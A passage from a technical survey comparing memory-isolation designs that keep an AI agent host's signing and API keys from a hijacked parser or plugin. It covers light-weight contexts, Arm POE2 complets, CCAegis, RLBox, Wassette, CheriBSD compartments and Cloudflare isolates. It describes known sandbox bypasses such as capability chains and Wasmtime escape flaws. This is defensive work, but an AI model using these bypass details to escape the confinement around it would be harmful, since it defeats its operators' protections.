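The parser can enter the signing context only by calling `lwSwitch`, and only if its own context holds a descriptor for it. It can't choose where to enter. A thread resumes where it last left the signing context or, on its first visit, where `lwCreate` returns. The only other entry points are signal handlers the signing context has installed. The kernel therefore doesn't need to scan the parser's machine code for dangerous instructions.

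This should stop many of the attacks on ERIM and Hodor, because the kernel looks up memory and files through the current context. However, the paper appeared four years before *PKU Pitfalls*, and its experiments don't include those attacks.

The protection also depends on which context created which. A parent context starts with full rights over its child, including the right to make system calls as the child. An attacker with that right could make the kernel write the key to a network connection. The host must give up these rights before any untrusted code runs, so a plugin that is malicious from the start must load after that.

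Contexts in one process still share several things:

- If any context calls `exit`, the whole process ends.
- A context can keep a thread indefinitely, which stops the work that thread was doing elsewhere.
- The kernel delivers a signal caused by a particular instruction, such as an invalid memory access, only to the context responsible. Other signals go to the root context, with which the process started, and to any contexts set up to share them. Those contexts can learn something about activity elsewhere in the process.
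- `fork` copies every context, so a new process also contains the signing context and its key.

Litton and colleagues accept the first two risks because, they argue, contexts belong to the same application, which would gain nothing by disabling itself. This argument is reasonable for a hijacked library if the host can restart, but less convincing for an agent with third-party plugins, whose developers may want to stop the agent.

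### The measured cost of contexts

In tests on FreeBSD 11.0 with 2.66 GHz Intel Xeon processors, a switch between contexts took a median of 2.01 microseconds, compared with 4.25 for processes and 4.12 for kernel threads. Switching contexts is faster because the same thread continues running, so the kernel doesn't have to wake and schedule another. The processor also labels its cached page-table entries by context, so the kernel doesn't have to discard them at each switch.

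To test key protection, the researchers put the private key of an NGINX web server in a separate context. The server took 100.4 seconds to complete 10,000 TLS handshakes, 0.7% longer than the 99.7 seconds it took without the extra context. The test suits light-weight contexts because each handshake includes a calculation with a 4,096-bit key that takes far longer than the context switches. The session keys, which the server uses much more often, stayed in ordinary memory. When the ERIM researchers protected session keys with light-weight contexts, NGINX lost at least 20% of its throughput.

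An invoice agent's workload is closer to the handshake test. At ten signatures a second, it would make 20 switches a second, which take about 40 microseconds, or 0.004% of one core's time.

A host can also use a context as a sandbox for the parser. It would create a context without secrets, run the parser there on one PDF and then discard the context, so that a hijacked parser couldn't affect the next invoice. Creating, entering and discarding a context took 87.7 microseconds if neither side wrote to memory. Each memory page that either side writes to has to be copied, and with 1,000 such pages the total was 3.05 milliseconds. At ten PDFs a second, sandboxing a parser that wrote to 1,000 memory pages per PDF would therefore use about 3% of one core, in addition to the parsing itself.

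The researchers used the same method to isolate requests in PHP, an interpreted language for web applications. They saved a context after the interpreter had started and returned to it for each request. The server no longer had to repeat the start-up work, so throughput rose from 226 to 616 requests a second. When PHP also cached its compiled scripts, the gain was proportionally smaller, from 1,288 to 1,701. An agent written in Python or JavaScript might be able to run plugins in a similar way, in a copy of the interpreter that has never held a key. The plugin would have to exchange data with the agent through shared memory because it couldn't use the agent's objects directly.

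A parent context can also control which system calls its child may make. When the child attempts a call it lacks permission for, the kernel passes the call to the parent, which can refuse it or make it on the child's behalf. In tests that monitored opening, reading and writing files, this took at most half as long as running the same checks in a separate process.

Large numbers of contexts can slow a busy server. With one context per connection, NGINX handled small requests as fast as without contexts up to about 6,500 simultaneous clients, but at 19,500 clients its throughput was up to 19% lower.

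### Wedge, Shreds and Secure Memory Views

A new light-weight context inherits everything that the programmer doesn't exclude. Bittau, Marchenko and colleagues (2008) chose the opposite default in *Wedge*, a system built into Linux, where a new compartment gets only what the programmer grants it. They argue that programmers can't reliably erase every secret before copying memory, because library functions may leave intermediate results there.

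A compartment in Wedge is called an sthread. It starts with a copy of the program's memory from just before the main function ran, when the program normally holds no secrets. The programmer tags each region of memory and lists the tags that the sthread may use. To use a secret, the sthread invokes a callgate, which runs trusted code with its own permissions. The kernel stores the callgate's entry point and permissions, so the caller can't alter them. Each callgate runs as a separate sthread, which is a variant of a Linux process, so a call involves the scheduler.

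The safer default makes existing programs harder to divide. To separate two parts of the Apache web server, the researchers had to identify 222 heap objects and 389 global variables, and missing one would have crashed the program. They wrote tools that find such objects by tracing a program's memory accesses, and changed 1,700 lines of code in total.

Wedge also shows how a narrow interface can limit a confused deputy. Its version of the OpenSSH login server keeps the private key behind a 280-line callgate. The callgate hashes the caller's data itself and signs only the hash, so a hijacked caller can't use the key to decrypt messages.

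*Shreds* (Chen, Reymondjohnson and colleagues, 2016) protects a section of a thread's execution. The programmer puts `shred_enter` before the sensitive code and `shred_exit` after it, and the thread can use a private pool of memory only between these calls. A kernel driver controls entry and exit using Arm's memory domains, which resemble protection keys except that only the kernel can change the register. Arm has dropped memory domains from its 64-bit architecture, so Shreds would need a different mechanism on current processors.

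Secure Memory Views, a Linux design also from 2016, gives threads in one process different rights to regions of memory. The parser would run on its own thread, and the access rights would change when the kernel switched threads.

### Arm POE2: rights that depend on the running code

All these systems enter the kernel at each switch. Arm's Permission Overlay Extension (POE) avoids this the same way Intel's protection keys do, although Liu, Gao and colleagues count only seven POE keys available for general use. As with Intel's keys, however, a malicious parser can change its own access rights.

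Sartakov (2026), in *Complets*, explains how a second version, POE2, removes that weakness. The access rights are in tables that the operating system manages, and the processor looks them up according to four things: the key of the page that contains the running code, the thread's state, the operation, and the target memory. The thread's state is a number in a new register called TINDEX. The processor makes up to three kinds of lookup:

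- It combines the code page's key with the thread's state to find the thread's current set of rights. The same lookup determines whether the code may run in that state.
- When the code reads or writes memory, the processor checks whether the current set of rights allows this for the target page's key.
- When the code runs TCHANGE, the instruction that changes the thread's state, the processor checks whether the current set of rights allows the requested state.

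The table adapts Sartakov's two-compartment example to the invoice host. The parser's pages have key 1, the signing function's pages have key 2, and a shared buffer has key 3.

| Running code | Thread state | What the thread may do |
|---|---|---|
| Parser (key 1) | 0 | Use the parser's memory and the buffer; change to state 1 |
| Parser (key 1) | 1 | Jump to the signing function, or change back to state 0; no access to data |
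| Signing function (key 2) | 1 | Use the signing key and the buffer; jump back to the parser |

To request a signature, the parser changes the thread's state to 1 and jumps to the signing function. Both steps are ordinary instructions, so the thread doesn't enter the kernel. The parser loses access to data after the first instruction, and the rights to the signing key apply only once the thread runs the signing function's code. To return, the thread jumps back to the parser's code and changes its state to 0. The parser can't give itself other rights, because it can't write to the tables and TCHANGE accepts only the states the tables permit.

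### Complets and their trampolines

POE2 has a weakness that light-weight contexts don't have. Once the thread is in state 1, the parser can jump to any instruction in the signing function. For instance, it could skip a check on the payee and jump straight to the code that signs. Arm processors can restrict jumps to marked landing points, but Sartakov notes that the caller can still choose a different landing point from the intended one.

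His solution is to put a short piece of trusted code, called a trampoline, between the compartments. He calls each compartment a complet and gives it a page key and a thread state that no other complet has. A trusted Monitor inside the process loads the complets, has the kernel set up the tables, and provides services such as writing to files. In the invoice host, it could also hold the signing key. A call from the parser to the Monitor then works as follows:

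1. The parser jumps to the trampoline. The thread still has the parser's state, so it can only jump back or change to the trampoline's state.
2. The trampoline changes the thread to its own state. It receives the number of the previous state, which identifies the parser as the caller.
3. The trampoline saves the parser's registers and loads the Monitor's. It can use the memory for this only in its own state.
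4. The trampoline changes to the Monitor's state and jumps to the function that handles the request.

An attacker can still jump into the middle of the trampoline but gains little. If the attacker skips step 2, the thread has no access to the saved registers and can't change to the Monitor's state. The trampoline has fewer than 100 instructions, so a developer can check them all.

Sartakov tested the design on Arm's Fixed Virtual Platform, a software model of a processor. A one-way call takes about 75 instructions, and the Linux support needed about 300 new lines of code. He gives no running times. The model reproduces what instructions do but not how long they take, and the speed of POE2 will depend on how chip designers store and cache the new tables. It is therefore too early to compare the performance of complets and ERIM.

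The Monitor replaces functions such as `write` with jumps to the trampoline, but hostile code could contain its own system-call instruction and so bypass the trampoline. POE2 can trap certain operations according to the thread's current rights, but Sartakov leaves that feature out of his example. Without such a restriction, the parser could open the key file directly, and it might also be able to use the kernel to read protected memory, as attackers did with ERIM. Light-weight contexts handle this better because each context has its own files and credentials as well as its own memory.

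### CCAegis: when the kernel itself is hostile

The kernel can read the signing key in all the designs above, so neither contexts nor POE2 tables protect the key from an attacker who takes over the kernel. *More Granular, Less Trust* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents CCAegis, which moves control of the boundary to the processor's firmware.

CCAegis uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which Arm designed mainly for confidential virtual machines. The processor checks a granule protection table as well as the operating system's page tables. The granule protection table controls access to each physical page, and only a monitor in the firmware can change it. CCAegis gives each protected program one such table for functions that handle keys and another for the rest of its code, while the operating system has a third. Only the table for key-handling functions allows access to the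 keys.

The developer marks where a key enters the program and where it becomes a harmless result, such as a signature. A modified compiler follows the data between these points and finds the functions that handle it. It inserts a call to the monitor at the start and end of each function it finds, and around any call that function makes to other code. When the invoice host signs a payment, the monitor switches that processor core to the table that includes the key. After the signature, the monitor clears the registers and switches back.

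The kernel still manages the program's memory and files. The monitor verifies the page tables because a hostile kernel could otherwise make the program write secrets to an unprotected page. The key file is encrypted, and the monitor decrypts it directly into protected memory.

These measures reduce the trusted code from the 26 million lines of Linux to about 480,000 lines of firmware, of which CCAegis adds 1,803. However, the compiler's analysis also has to be correct. Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some flows of secret data, for example through assembly code, and a missed copy could stay in ordinary memory. They exclude side channels and bugs in the functions that handle keys.

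The researchers checked that the system worked on the same Arm software model that Sartakov used. They measured its speed on a Rock Pi 4B, a small development board that lacks the required hardware. There they substituted similar operations for the missing ones, so the results are estimates:

| Test | Slowdown with CCAegis |
|---|---|
| Encrypting 10 MB with the library libhydrogen | 0.6% |
| NGINX, up to 80 simultaneous clients | Below 10% |
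| NGINX, 350 simultaneous clients | 42.7% |
| Encrypting 2,048 bytes with AES-128 in the library wolfSSL | 75% |

Gaining access to the keys took 1,211 processor cycles and giving it up took 1,269, or about 1.4 microseconds together at 1.8 GHz. In the wolfSSL test, each encryption took 27 microseconds longer, about the time needed to gain and give up access 20 times. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how often the program moves between key-handling functions and other code.

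Liu, Jiang and colleagues expect less overhead for programs that seldom use a secret, such as a machine-learning service that reads an API token. An agent host would also be such a program. But the monitor would first have to support more system calls, since it now covers only file access and key generation.

### What a developer can use now

None of these systems is ready for an agent that handles real payments:

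| Design | What it ran on | Obstacle today |
|---|---|---|
| Light-weight contexts | Ordinary Intel servers | Needs a modified FreeBSD 11.0 |
| Wedge | Ordinary Linux computers | Written for Linux 2.6.19 |
| Shreds | Arm processors with memory domains | 64-bit Arm has no memory domains |
| Secure Memory Views | A modified Linux kernel | Research prototype |
| Complets | Software model | Needs processors with POE2 |
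| CCAegis | Software model and a board with simulated features | Needs processors with Arm's confidential computing features |

Light-weight contexts are the easiest to try, because they need no special processor. The *Light-Weight Contexts* project page links to the code and its documentation. But FreeBSD ended support for its version 11 series in 2021, so a developer would have to port the changes to a current kernel and maintain them. The CCAegis code is also public, but Liu, Jiang and colleagues found no hardware with the necessary features.

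A developer who wants a boundary controlled by the kernel can put the signing key in a separate process under a different user account. The operating system then keeps the two processes' memory, files and credentials separate, and on Linux the developer can restrict the parser further with Landlock and seccomp. In Litton and colleagues' measurements, switching between processes took 2.24 microseconds longer than switching between light-weight contexts. At ten signatures a second, this adds about 45 microseconds of processor time per second, which is far too little to justify maintaining a modified kernel.

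## RLBox in Firefox and library compartments in CheriBSD

RLBox and CheriBSD leave a library in the host's process but limit the addresses its code can use. RLBox is a C++ framework that Firefox uses to sandbox third-party libraries on ordinary computers. CheriBSD is an operating system for processors with CHERI, a design in which every pointer carries its own limits. With RLBox, a trusted compiler produces the library's machine code, and with CHERI, the processor checks every memory access, so neither has to search that code for dangerous instructions the way ERIM does.

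### A base address and a 32-bit offset

RLBox relies on software fault isolation, in which a compiler confines a library's memory accesses to one region. Firefox's developers first compile the library to WebAssembly. A tool called wasm2c then translates the WebAssembly into C, and the browser's normal compiler turns that C into native code. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) explains that Firefox ships no WebAssembly files because the format is only an intermediate step. This step prevents the library from accessing memory outside its region or jumping to unexpected parts of the program.

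The region is called linear memory, and a pointer into it is a 32-bit offset from its start. For each read or write, the compiled code adds the offset to a base address, which is stored outside linear memory so that the library can't change it.

Suppose the invoice host confines its PDF parser this way, with these addresses:

- Linear memory starts at the base address, 0x7f1000000000. The parser uses 16 MiB of it, up to 0x7f1000ffffff.
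- The API key is in the host's own heap, at 0x55d0c2a41e40.

An attacker who has hijacked the parser learns the key's address and tries to read the key. A pointer in the parser can hold only the last 32 bits of the address, 0xc2a41e40. The compiled code adds them to the base and gets 0x7f10c2a41e40, which is far from the key and beyond the parser's 16 MiB. The read fails, either because the code checks the offset against the size of linear memory or because the host has reserved the addresses after linear memory as inaccessible guard pages. No other offset can reach the key, because the key lies below the base and offsets are never negative. A key above the base would be just as safe if the check or the guard pages covered every address the code can produce.

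The parser can't get around this through the kernel the way attackers did with ERIM. According to the *Security* page in the documentation for Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, WebAssembly code can't make system calls directly and can use only the functions that the host links to it. The parser therefore can't open the signing key's file or have the GPU driver copy out the weights. It also can't overwrite return addresses, because they are outside linear memory.

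These restrictions apply to a malicious parser as well as a buggy or hijacked one, and Mozilla lists supply-chain attacks among the threats that RLBox addresses. But the developer has to compile the parser from source, because a native binary from the parser's author wouldn't contain the restrictions.

### Lengths and pointers from the parser

Software fault isolation restricts the parser but not the host, which can still leak the API key by using what the parser returns without checking it. Suppose the host copies the extracted text into a 4 KiB buffer on its heap, then sends the model as many bytes as the parser reported. If the parser reports 64 KiB, the host also sends 60 KiB of other heap data, which may include the key. A false pointer is worse, because if the parser gives the key's address as the location of the text, the host copies the key into the buffer.

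Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020), in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, report that they made many such mistakes while sandboxing libraries by hand, and found some only after building RLBox. RLBox uses the C++ type system to find the places where these mistakes can occur. It wraps every value from the sandbox in a type called `tainted`, so an integer becomes a `tainted<int>`. The host can add to a tainted value or store it, but the result stays tainted. If the host uses a tainted value to decide a branch, or passes it to a function that expects a plain integer, the program doesn't compile.

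The developer removes the taint from the length by writing a short validator, which in the example would accept only values from 0 to 4,096. RLBox handles pointers itself. It converts each one between the parser's 32-bit form and the host's 64-bit form and checks that it points into the sandbox's memory. It also refuses to pass the host's own pointers into the sandbox, where they would reveal the host's memory layout to an attacker.

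If the length is in shared memory, RLBox makes the developer copy it into the host's memory before validating it, much as the Endokernel copies system-call arguments. RLBox offers a similar check for values that the host reads several times.

The parser may also need to call functions in the host, for instance to request more of the PDF. It can call only functions the developer has registered, and the arguments it passes are tainted. The developer still has to consider what happens if the parser calls one at an unexpected time.

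Narayan and colleagues assume that the validators are correct, and RLBox can't verify this. A validator also can't check whether the text is true, so a hijacked invoice parser could still cause a false payment, whereas a hijacked image decoder can at worst change how images look.

### Six libraries in Firefox

Firefox first used RLBox in 2020 for Graphite, a library that lays out text in certain fonts, on Linux and then on Mac. Versions 95 and 96 extended it to all supported platforms and added four libraries. Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing*, the documentation in the browser's source code, now lists six:

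| Library | Function |
|---|---|
| Graphite | Lays out text in Graphite fonts |
| Hunspell | Checks spelling |
| Ogg | Unpacks audio and video files |
| Expat | Parses XML |
| Woff2 | Decompresses web fonts |
| SoundTouch | Changes the speed and pitch of audio |

The JPEG and PNG decoders that the researchers sandboxed in their prototype are not on the list. Mozilla wrote in 2021 that some components depend too much on shared memory, or are too sensitive to delays, to be sandboxed this way. Mozilla also pays security researchers who find a way out of the sandbox, even if they haven't found a bug in the library inside it.

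Some builds of Firefox lack this isolation. If a developer turns it off or compiles for a big-endian processor, the build links the libraries as ordinary native code. The RLBox functions still work but no longer confine the libraries. Anyone who adopts RLBox for an agent should therefore check which kind of sandbox the finished program contains.

### Running time and porting effort

The prototype used Native Client, an older Google system for software fault isolation, to confine six libraries for images, video, audio and decompression. The researchers compared it with a version that ran the libraries in separate processes. They measured page loading on 11 websites.

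| | Native Client | Separate processes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty function call (0.02 microseconds without a sandbox) | 0.22 microseconds | 0.47 microseconds if the process waits actively, 7.4 if it sleeps |
| Page loading | 3% slower | 13% slower |
| Peak memory | 25% more | 18% more |
| Memory for each sandbox | 1.6 MB | 2.4 MB |

The slowdown affects page loading much less, because a browser also spends a lot of time on other work. Decoding most JPEG images took 23% to 32% longer with Native Client. When the researchers switched to WebAssembly for production, the Graphite code took 85% longer and Firefox's font rendering 50% longer. They blamed the immature WebAssembly compilers of the time. But calls into the sandbox became faster, taking about as long as an ordinary function call.

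For the invoice agent, the parser's speed would matter more than the time spent on calls. At ten PDFs a second and 1,000 calls per PDF, calls of 0.22 microseconds each would take 0.22% of one core's time. But if parsing a PDF normally took 20 milliseconds, an 85% slowdown, which ERIM would avoid, would add 17 milliseconds per PDF, or 17% of a core's time in total.

Porting a library took a little over two days and about 180 lines of code on average. The average time excludes the JPEG and PNG decoders, which the researchers ported while still building RLBox. Across all six libraries, RLBox found 100 places where the host had to check a value. The developers covered these with 35 validators, which averaged no more than four lines in any library. The researchers considered the validators the hardest part because writing them requires knowing what each value means.

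Narayan and colleagues also used RLBox outside the browser, to confine bcrypt, a C library for hashing passwords, inside a Node.js module. The change took two hours and 75 lines of code and added 27% throughput overhead. An agent host that runs on Node.js could confine a native PDF parser the same way, but it could not confine a plugin written in JavaScript, a limitation ERIM shares.

Mozilla chose RLBox partly because moving a library to another process usually means rewriting the code that calls it, which is more work than an XML parser justifies. An invoice host that makes one call per PDF has less reason to avoid a separate process. Even at 7.4 microseconds a call, handling ten PDFs a second would add only 74 microseconds of delay each second.

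### Wassette: WebAssembly for agent tools

Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) describes an open-source MCP server that uses Wasmtime to run each agent tool as a WebAssembly component, a module with a typed description of its functions. The agent host normally starts Wassette as a child process. When the model requests a new tool and the user confirms, Wassette downloads the component from a registry and presents its functions to the model as MCP tools.

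Two boundaries then separate the tool from the agent's secrets. Linear memory confines the tool within Wassette's process, and the agent host keeps its keys in a different process. An attacker who escaped linear memory would still gain Wassette's rights, which may include permission to read the file that holds the signing key.

A component starts with no access to files, the network or environment variables. Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* describes how users grant each separately. They could let the invoice parser read one folder of PDFs and nothing else, and limit its memory use. For a tool that calls a web service, they can name the permitted hosts.

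Wassette protects a credential less well when the tool needs to use it. The documentation's example grants a component the environment variable `API_KEY`, which gives the tool the real key. The list of hosts limits where the tool can send the key, but the tool can also put it in its reply to the model. Microsoft also mentions that the model sometimes needs a prompt such as "please fix the permission errors", and a user who types this routinely may approve access that the tool doesn't need.

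Developers have to rewrite existing MCP servers as functions that compile to WebAssembly. Microsoft calls this the largest obstacle to adoption and was exploring AI tools to help with the rewriting. The project has examples in Python, JavaScript, Rust and Go. A Python parser that wraps a C library would need a WebAssembly version of that library too.

### Errors in the address calculation

WebAssembly's security properties hold only if the runtime is implemented correctly, according to *Security and Correctness in Wasmtime* (2022). In 2023, Wasmtime's developers fixed a bug, present under the default settings, in the address calculation that keeps the API key out of reach. According to GitLab's advisory database, a module could read and write up to about 34 GB from the base of its memory, while Wasmtime protected at most 6 GB.

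More flaws in Wasmtime became public in April 2026, after developers had spent three weeks searching it with tools based on language models (Bytecode Alliance, *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories*, 2026). *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) announced fixes for 12 flaws, two of them critical because they let code escape from the sandbox.

Neither of the two critical flaws affected a default installation. One was in Winch, an optional compiler. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-34987* explains that Winch kept a 32-bit offset in a 64-bit register and assumed that the upper bits were zero. When they weren't, the sum of base and offset could lie outside linear memory, and guard pages didn't reliably prevent this. The other flaw was in the standard compiler, but it affected only 64-bit Arm processors on which the operator had turned off Spectre protections, according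 to Julia's *Wasmtime* advisory.

Firefox uses wasm2c instead of Wasmtime, so these flaws don't affect its sandboxes, but an error in wasm2c or the C compiler could have the same result. Narayan and colleagues exclude Spectre and other side channels from the attacks they protect against. Wasmtime blocks some forms of Spectre, and its developers describe the rest as a subject of research.

### Pointers that software can't forge

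CHERI, which the University of Cambridge developed with partners including Arm, replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as 128 bits long. Half of it holds the address, and the other half holds the bounds of the memory it covers and permissions such as read, write and execute. The processor separately keeps one more bit, the tag, which marks the capability as valid.

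If the invoice host loads a 192 KiB PDF at 0x41500000, it can give the parser a read-only capability that covers the addresses from 0x41500000 up to, but not including, 0x41530000. If the parser tries to read the byte at 0x41530000, just past the end of the file, the processor stops the program. CHERI can catch an over-read like Heartbleed's this way without dividing the program into compartments.

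A hijacked parser can't make a capability for the API key from its address. It can write the right 128 bits to memory, but the tag bit stays clear, so the processor doesn't accept them as a capability. The parser can derive a new capability only from one it already has, and the new one can't cover more memory or grant more rights than the original.

Capabilities can also be sealed. Code can't change a sealed capability or use it to access memory until it is unsealed with a matching key, which is itself a capability. A type of sealed capability called a sentry lets code call a function only at its intended entry point, much like ERIM's call gates.

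### How CheriBSD separates libraries

CheriBSD is a version of FreeBSD for these processors. Its c18n feature, short for compartmentalisation, puts each of a program's libraries in its own compartment. It relies mainly on the dynamic linker, the code that loads libraries and connects their calls to one another. The linker gives the parser capabilities for its own code and data and for the functions it imports. With c18n, the parser also has its own stack.

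When the host needs to parse a PDF, it passes the parser a capability for the document. This lets them share exactly the document's bytes without copying them, whereas separate processes can share memory only in whole pages.

The parser can sometimes reach more memory than its initial capabilities cover. If memory covered by one of them contains another capability, the parser may be able to load and use that one too, and so on. The API key is protected only if no such chain leads to it, so a single capability left in the wrong place can expose it.

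### Four ways out of a compartment

Guzairov and colleagues looked for such chains on Morello, Arm's prototype board with CHERI. They assumed an attacker who controls the code of one unprivileged library, for instance through a compromised supplier, and who can call common functions in the C library. They tested CheriBSD and Morello Linux, which leaves most of the work of building compartments to the developer. They found four kinds of bypass:

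| Bypass | Cause | Morello Linux | CheriBSD with its protections on | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the stack | Earlier functions leave capabilities on a shared stack | Works | Blocked | A separate stack for each compartment, as in c18n |
| Using a linker handle | `dlopen`, which loads a library, returns a pointer to the linker's internal records | Works | Works | Seal the handle |
| Searching reused heap memory | The allocator doesn't clear freed memory | Works | Works | Clear freed memory, or use separate allocators |
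| Keeping a pointer to freed memory | The pointer still works when the host reuses the memory | Works | Blocked | Cancel old capabilities before reuse, as CheriBSD does |

A malicious library can do the most damage with the linker handle. The linker needs broad access to every library to load it, and the linker's records contain capabilities with that access. On CheriBSD, the researchers' malicious library used these capabilities to read an RSA private key that the main program had generated with OpenSSL, even though compartments were active.

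This demonstration was easier because they had used a debugger beforehand to find roughly where the key was, and because the program stored the key as text with a recognisable heading. They expect a binary key to be harder to find, but still possible.

Sealing the private key would prevent a library from using a stolen capability for it, but the unsealing capability would then need protection too. In a Morello Linux example program that sealed a secret, the researchers found the unsealing capability on the stack and used it. On CheriBSD, they also found a second copy of the RSA key, which sealing the first wouldn't have protected.

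The two heap attacks succeed only if the program happens to have stored a useful capability in memory that it later frees. They failed against the Morello Linux example because it kept its secrets elsewhere. Earlier work found that snmalloc, an alternative allocator, resists the search of reused memory.

Guzairov and colleagues blame the operating systems, compilers and linkers, not CHERI. That seems fair, because none of the attacks forges a capability. But an agent's operator depends on that software as much as on the processor, and c18n is still experimental. The researchers had not tested a sealed linker handle. They also excluded direct system calls and files such as `/proc/self/mem`, so their results don't show whether CheriBSD would withstand the attacks that defeated ERIM.

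### Source code or a new processor

| | RLBox | Wassette | CheriBSD with c18n |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parser | Compile its source to WebAssembly | Rewrite it as a component and compile it to WebAssembly | Compile its source for CHERI |
| The agent host | Change the C++ code that calls the parser and write validators | Connect it to an MCP server | Compile it for CHERI |
| Processor | Ordinary | Ordinary | CHERI, such as Arm's Morello prototype |
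| Operating system | Ordinary | Ordinary | CheriBSD |

A company that wants to confine a C parser inside its agent host today can use RLBox, which Firefox has used since 2020. CheriBSD would probably require fewer changes to the parser's and host's source code, but the company would have to move the whole agent to a prototype computer. If the parser is available only as an ordinary binary, neither RLBox nor CheriBSD can confine it, and the host has to run it in a separate process.

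## Cloudflare Workers: many tenants' code in one process

Firefox uses RLBox to confine libraries that its own developers chose. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has a harder problem because its Workers service runs code from thousands of customers who have no reason to trust one another. Cloudflare puts many customers' code and secrets in the same process, and now offers the same arrangement for code that AI agents write.

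### Isolates

Workers uses V8, Google's JavaScript engine for Chrome. V8 runs each customer's script in an isolate, an instance of the engine with its own heap. A script can refer only to objects in its own isolate, and JavaScript has no operation for reading a raw address. Customers can upload JavaScript or WebAssembly but not native binaries, so V8 generates all the machine code that runs for them. The isolates stay separate as long as V8 generates that code correctly.

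Cloudflare's *Security model* explains why customers share a process. Every customer's code runs in every Cloudflare location, and some locations have room for only a few machines, so one machine may run code for thousands of active customers. That leaves each customer a couple of megabytes of memory. Many scripts finish in a fraction of a millisecond, and a single core can switch between customers thousands of times a second. Cloudflare estimates that giving each customer a separate process could easily use ten times as much processor time.

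A second sandbox surrounds the whole process. After the runtime starts, but before it loads any customer's code, Cloudflare uses Linux namespaces and seccomp to remove all its access to files and the network. The runtime can then communicate only with other processes on the same machine. One of these checks and forwards web requests. Another supplies each customer's code and secrets, but only if the runtime presents the right decryption key. The private keys for HTTPS connections never enter the runtime. An attacker who escaped from an isolate would therefore be unable to open any files, but could read the secrets of other customers whose code was loaded at the time.

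V8 is large and complicated, and Varda, Pai and Gupta concede in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. Cloudflare normally deploys a V8 security fix within 24 hours of its publication, but that doesn't help against a bug that attackers find first.

### Dynamic Workers for agent-written code

Some agents now write a short program that calls several tools, instead of calling them one at a time. A malicious user may have influenced that program. In March 2026, Cloudflare opened a public beta of Dynamic Workers, which let one Worker create another and supply its code at run time. According to Varda and colleagues, an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, while a container takes hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of megabytes. An agent can therefore create an isolate for one task and discard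 it afterwards.

The invoice host could be a Worker that holds the API key and the signing key. For each PDF, it would do the following:

1. It loads the parser as a Dynamic Worker and blocks the parser's internet access.
2. It passes the parser the PDF's bytes. The parser has no file system of the host's to search and receives no credentials unless the host passes them.
3. It receives the extracted text, checks it and signs the payment itself.

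Some tools need more than this. The host can give a tool an object with a few chosen methods, such as one that reads a chat room's history, and the tool can call nothing else in the host. For a tool that uses a web service, the host can intercept each request and add the API key on the way out, so the tool never receives the key. Varda and colleagues prefer the object with chosen methods where possible, because to filter web requests safely, the host would have to interpret every request the service accepts.

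The parser must be in JavaScript, Python or WebAssembly, so a C library would have to be compiled to WebAssembly, as with RLBox. The planned price is $0.002 a day for each distinct Worker, on top of the usual charges for processor time and calls. A host that reuses one parser would pay $0.002 a day for it. If the model wrote new code for each of ten PDFs a second, this charge would be $1,728 a day.

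A Dynamic Worker usually runs on the same machine, and the same thread, as the Worker that created it. The parser and the signing key are then in one address space, separated only by V8 and the measures described below.

### Protection keys at random

*Safe in the sandbox* (Corry and Gupta, September 2025) describes changes to V8 that put each isolate's heap under a memory protection key. While a script runs, its thread can access only the heaps that carry its isolate's key, because the PKRU register blocks the others. If a bug in V8 makes the script try to read another customer's heap, the processor stops the read. Cloudflare then ends the script and investigates.

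The small number of keys is again the difficulty. V8 already uses a few to protect the machine code it generates, which leaves about 12. At first, Cloudflare gave each isolate one of these at random. Any two isolates then have a 1 in 12 chance of sharing a key, so the processor traps about 92% of stray reads from one isolate into another. On a machine with 3,000 isolates, about 250 would share each key.

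The 92% figure understates how well the trap deters repeated attempts. An attacker who picked victims blindly would have a 1 in 1,728 chance of reading from three of them before the processor trapped a read. But an attacker who needs only one secret and can try from many accounts might accept odds of 1 in 12.

### The V8 sandbox and rotating keys

Cloudflare closes this gap for one class of bug by combining the keys with the V8 sandbox, which limits the addresses that a script's data can point to. Inside the sandbox, V8 stores a reference to an object as a 32-bit offset from a base address, much like the pointers in RLBox. An attacker who corrupts such a reference can only point it somewhere else in the same 4 GiB. Another 4 GiB hold buffers, so the sandbox takes up 8 GiB of address space, most of it not backed by physical memory. V8 originally allowed only one sandbox per process. Cloudflare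 paid the software company Igalia to change that, and now gives each isolate its own sandbox.

An attacker who can corrupt data in the sandbox can still read outside it by falsifying an array's length and then using a huge index. With 8-byte elements and a 32-bit index, the read can land up to 32 GiB beyond the sandbox. V8 normally leaves 32 GiB of inaccessible addresses on either side to catch such reads. Cloudflare doesn't have enough address space for these gaps. A Linux process on most of its machines has 128 TiB of addresses, which is enough for 16,384 sandboxes side by side, but only about 3,276 with a 32 GiB gap after each.

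Cloudflare therefore packs the sandboxes tightly and assigns the keys in rotation. With 12 keys, the next sandbox with the same key begins 88 GiB after the end of the first. A read that goes up to 32 GiB too far can reach only the four nearest sandboxes on that side, whose keys all differ from the first sandbox's, so the processor traps every such read instead of only 11 in 12.

The rotation covers only reads that start from an array inside the sandbox. How much the keys help depends on what a bug lets the attacker do:

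| Attacker's ability | Random keys | Sandboxes with rotating keys |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt array lengths and indexes in the attacker's own sandbox | Trap about 11 of 12 reads of other isolates | Trap all reads of neighbouring sandboxes within 32 GiB |
| Read any chosen address | Trap the read unless the victim has the same key | The same; every twelfth sandbox stays readable |
| Run arbitrary machine code | No protection | No protection |

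The last row reflects Corry and Gupta's explicit assumption that an attacker can corrupt data but cannot run arbitrary machine code, which could switch the protection keys off. ERIM scans the program for such code, while Cloudflare refuses native code and relies on V8 not to generate harmful code. If a V8 bug let an attacker run arbitrary machine code, they could access every heap in the process.

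An agent developer who wants to copy the design has to refuse native code too, which on Node.js excludes third-party native extensions.

### How speculation leaks data

V8 can enforce every rule correctly and still leak data because processors use speculative execution. When a program checks a condition, such as whether an index lies within an array, the processor may have to wait for the data it needs. Meanwhile, it predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and takes the other path.

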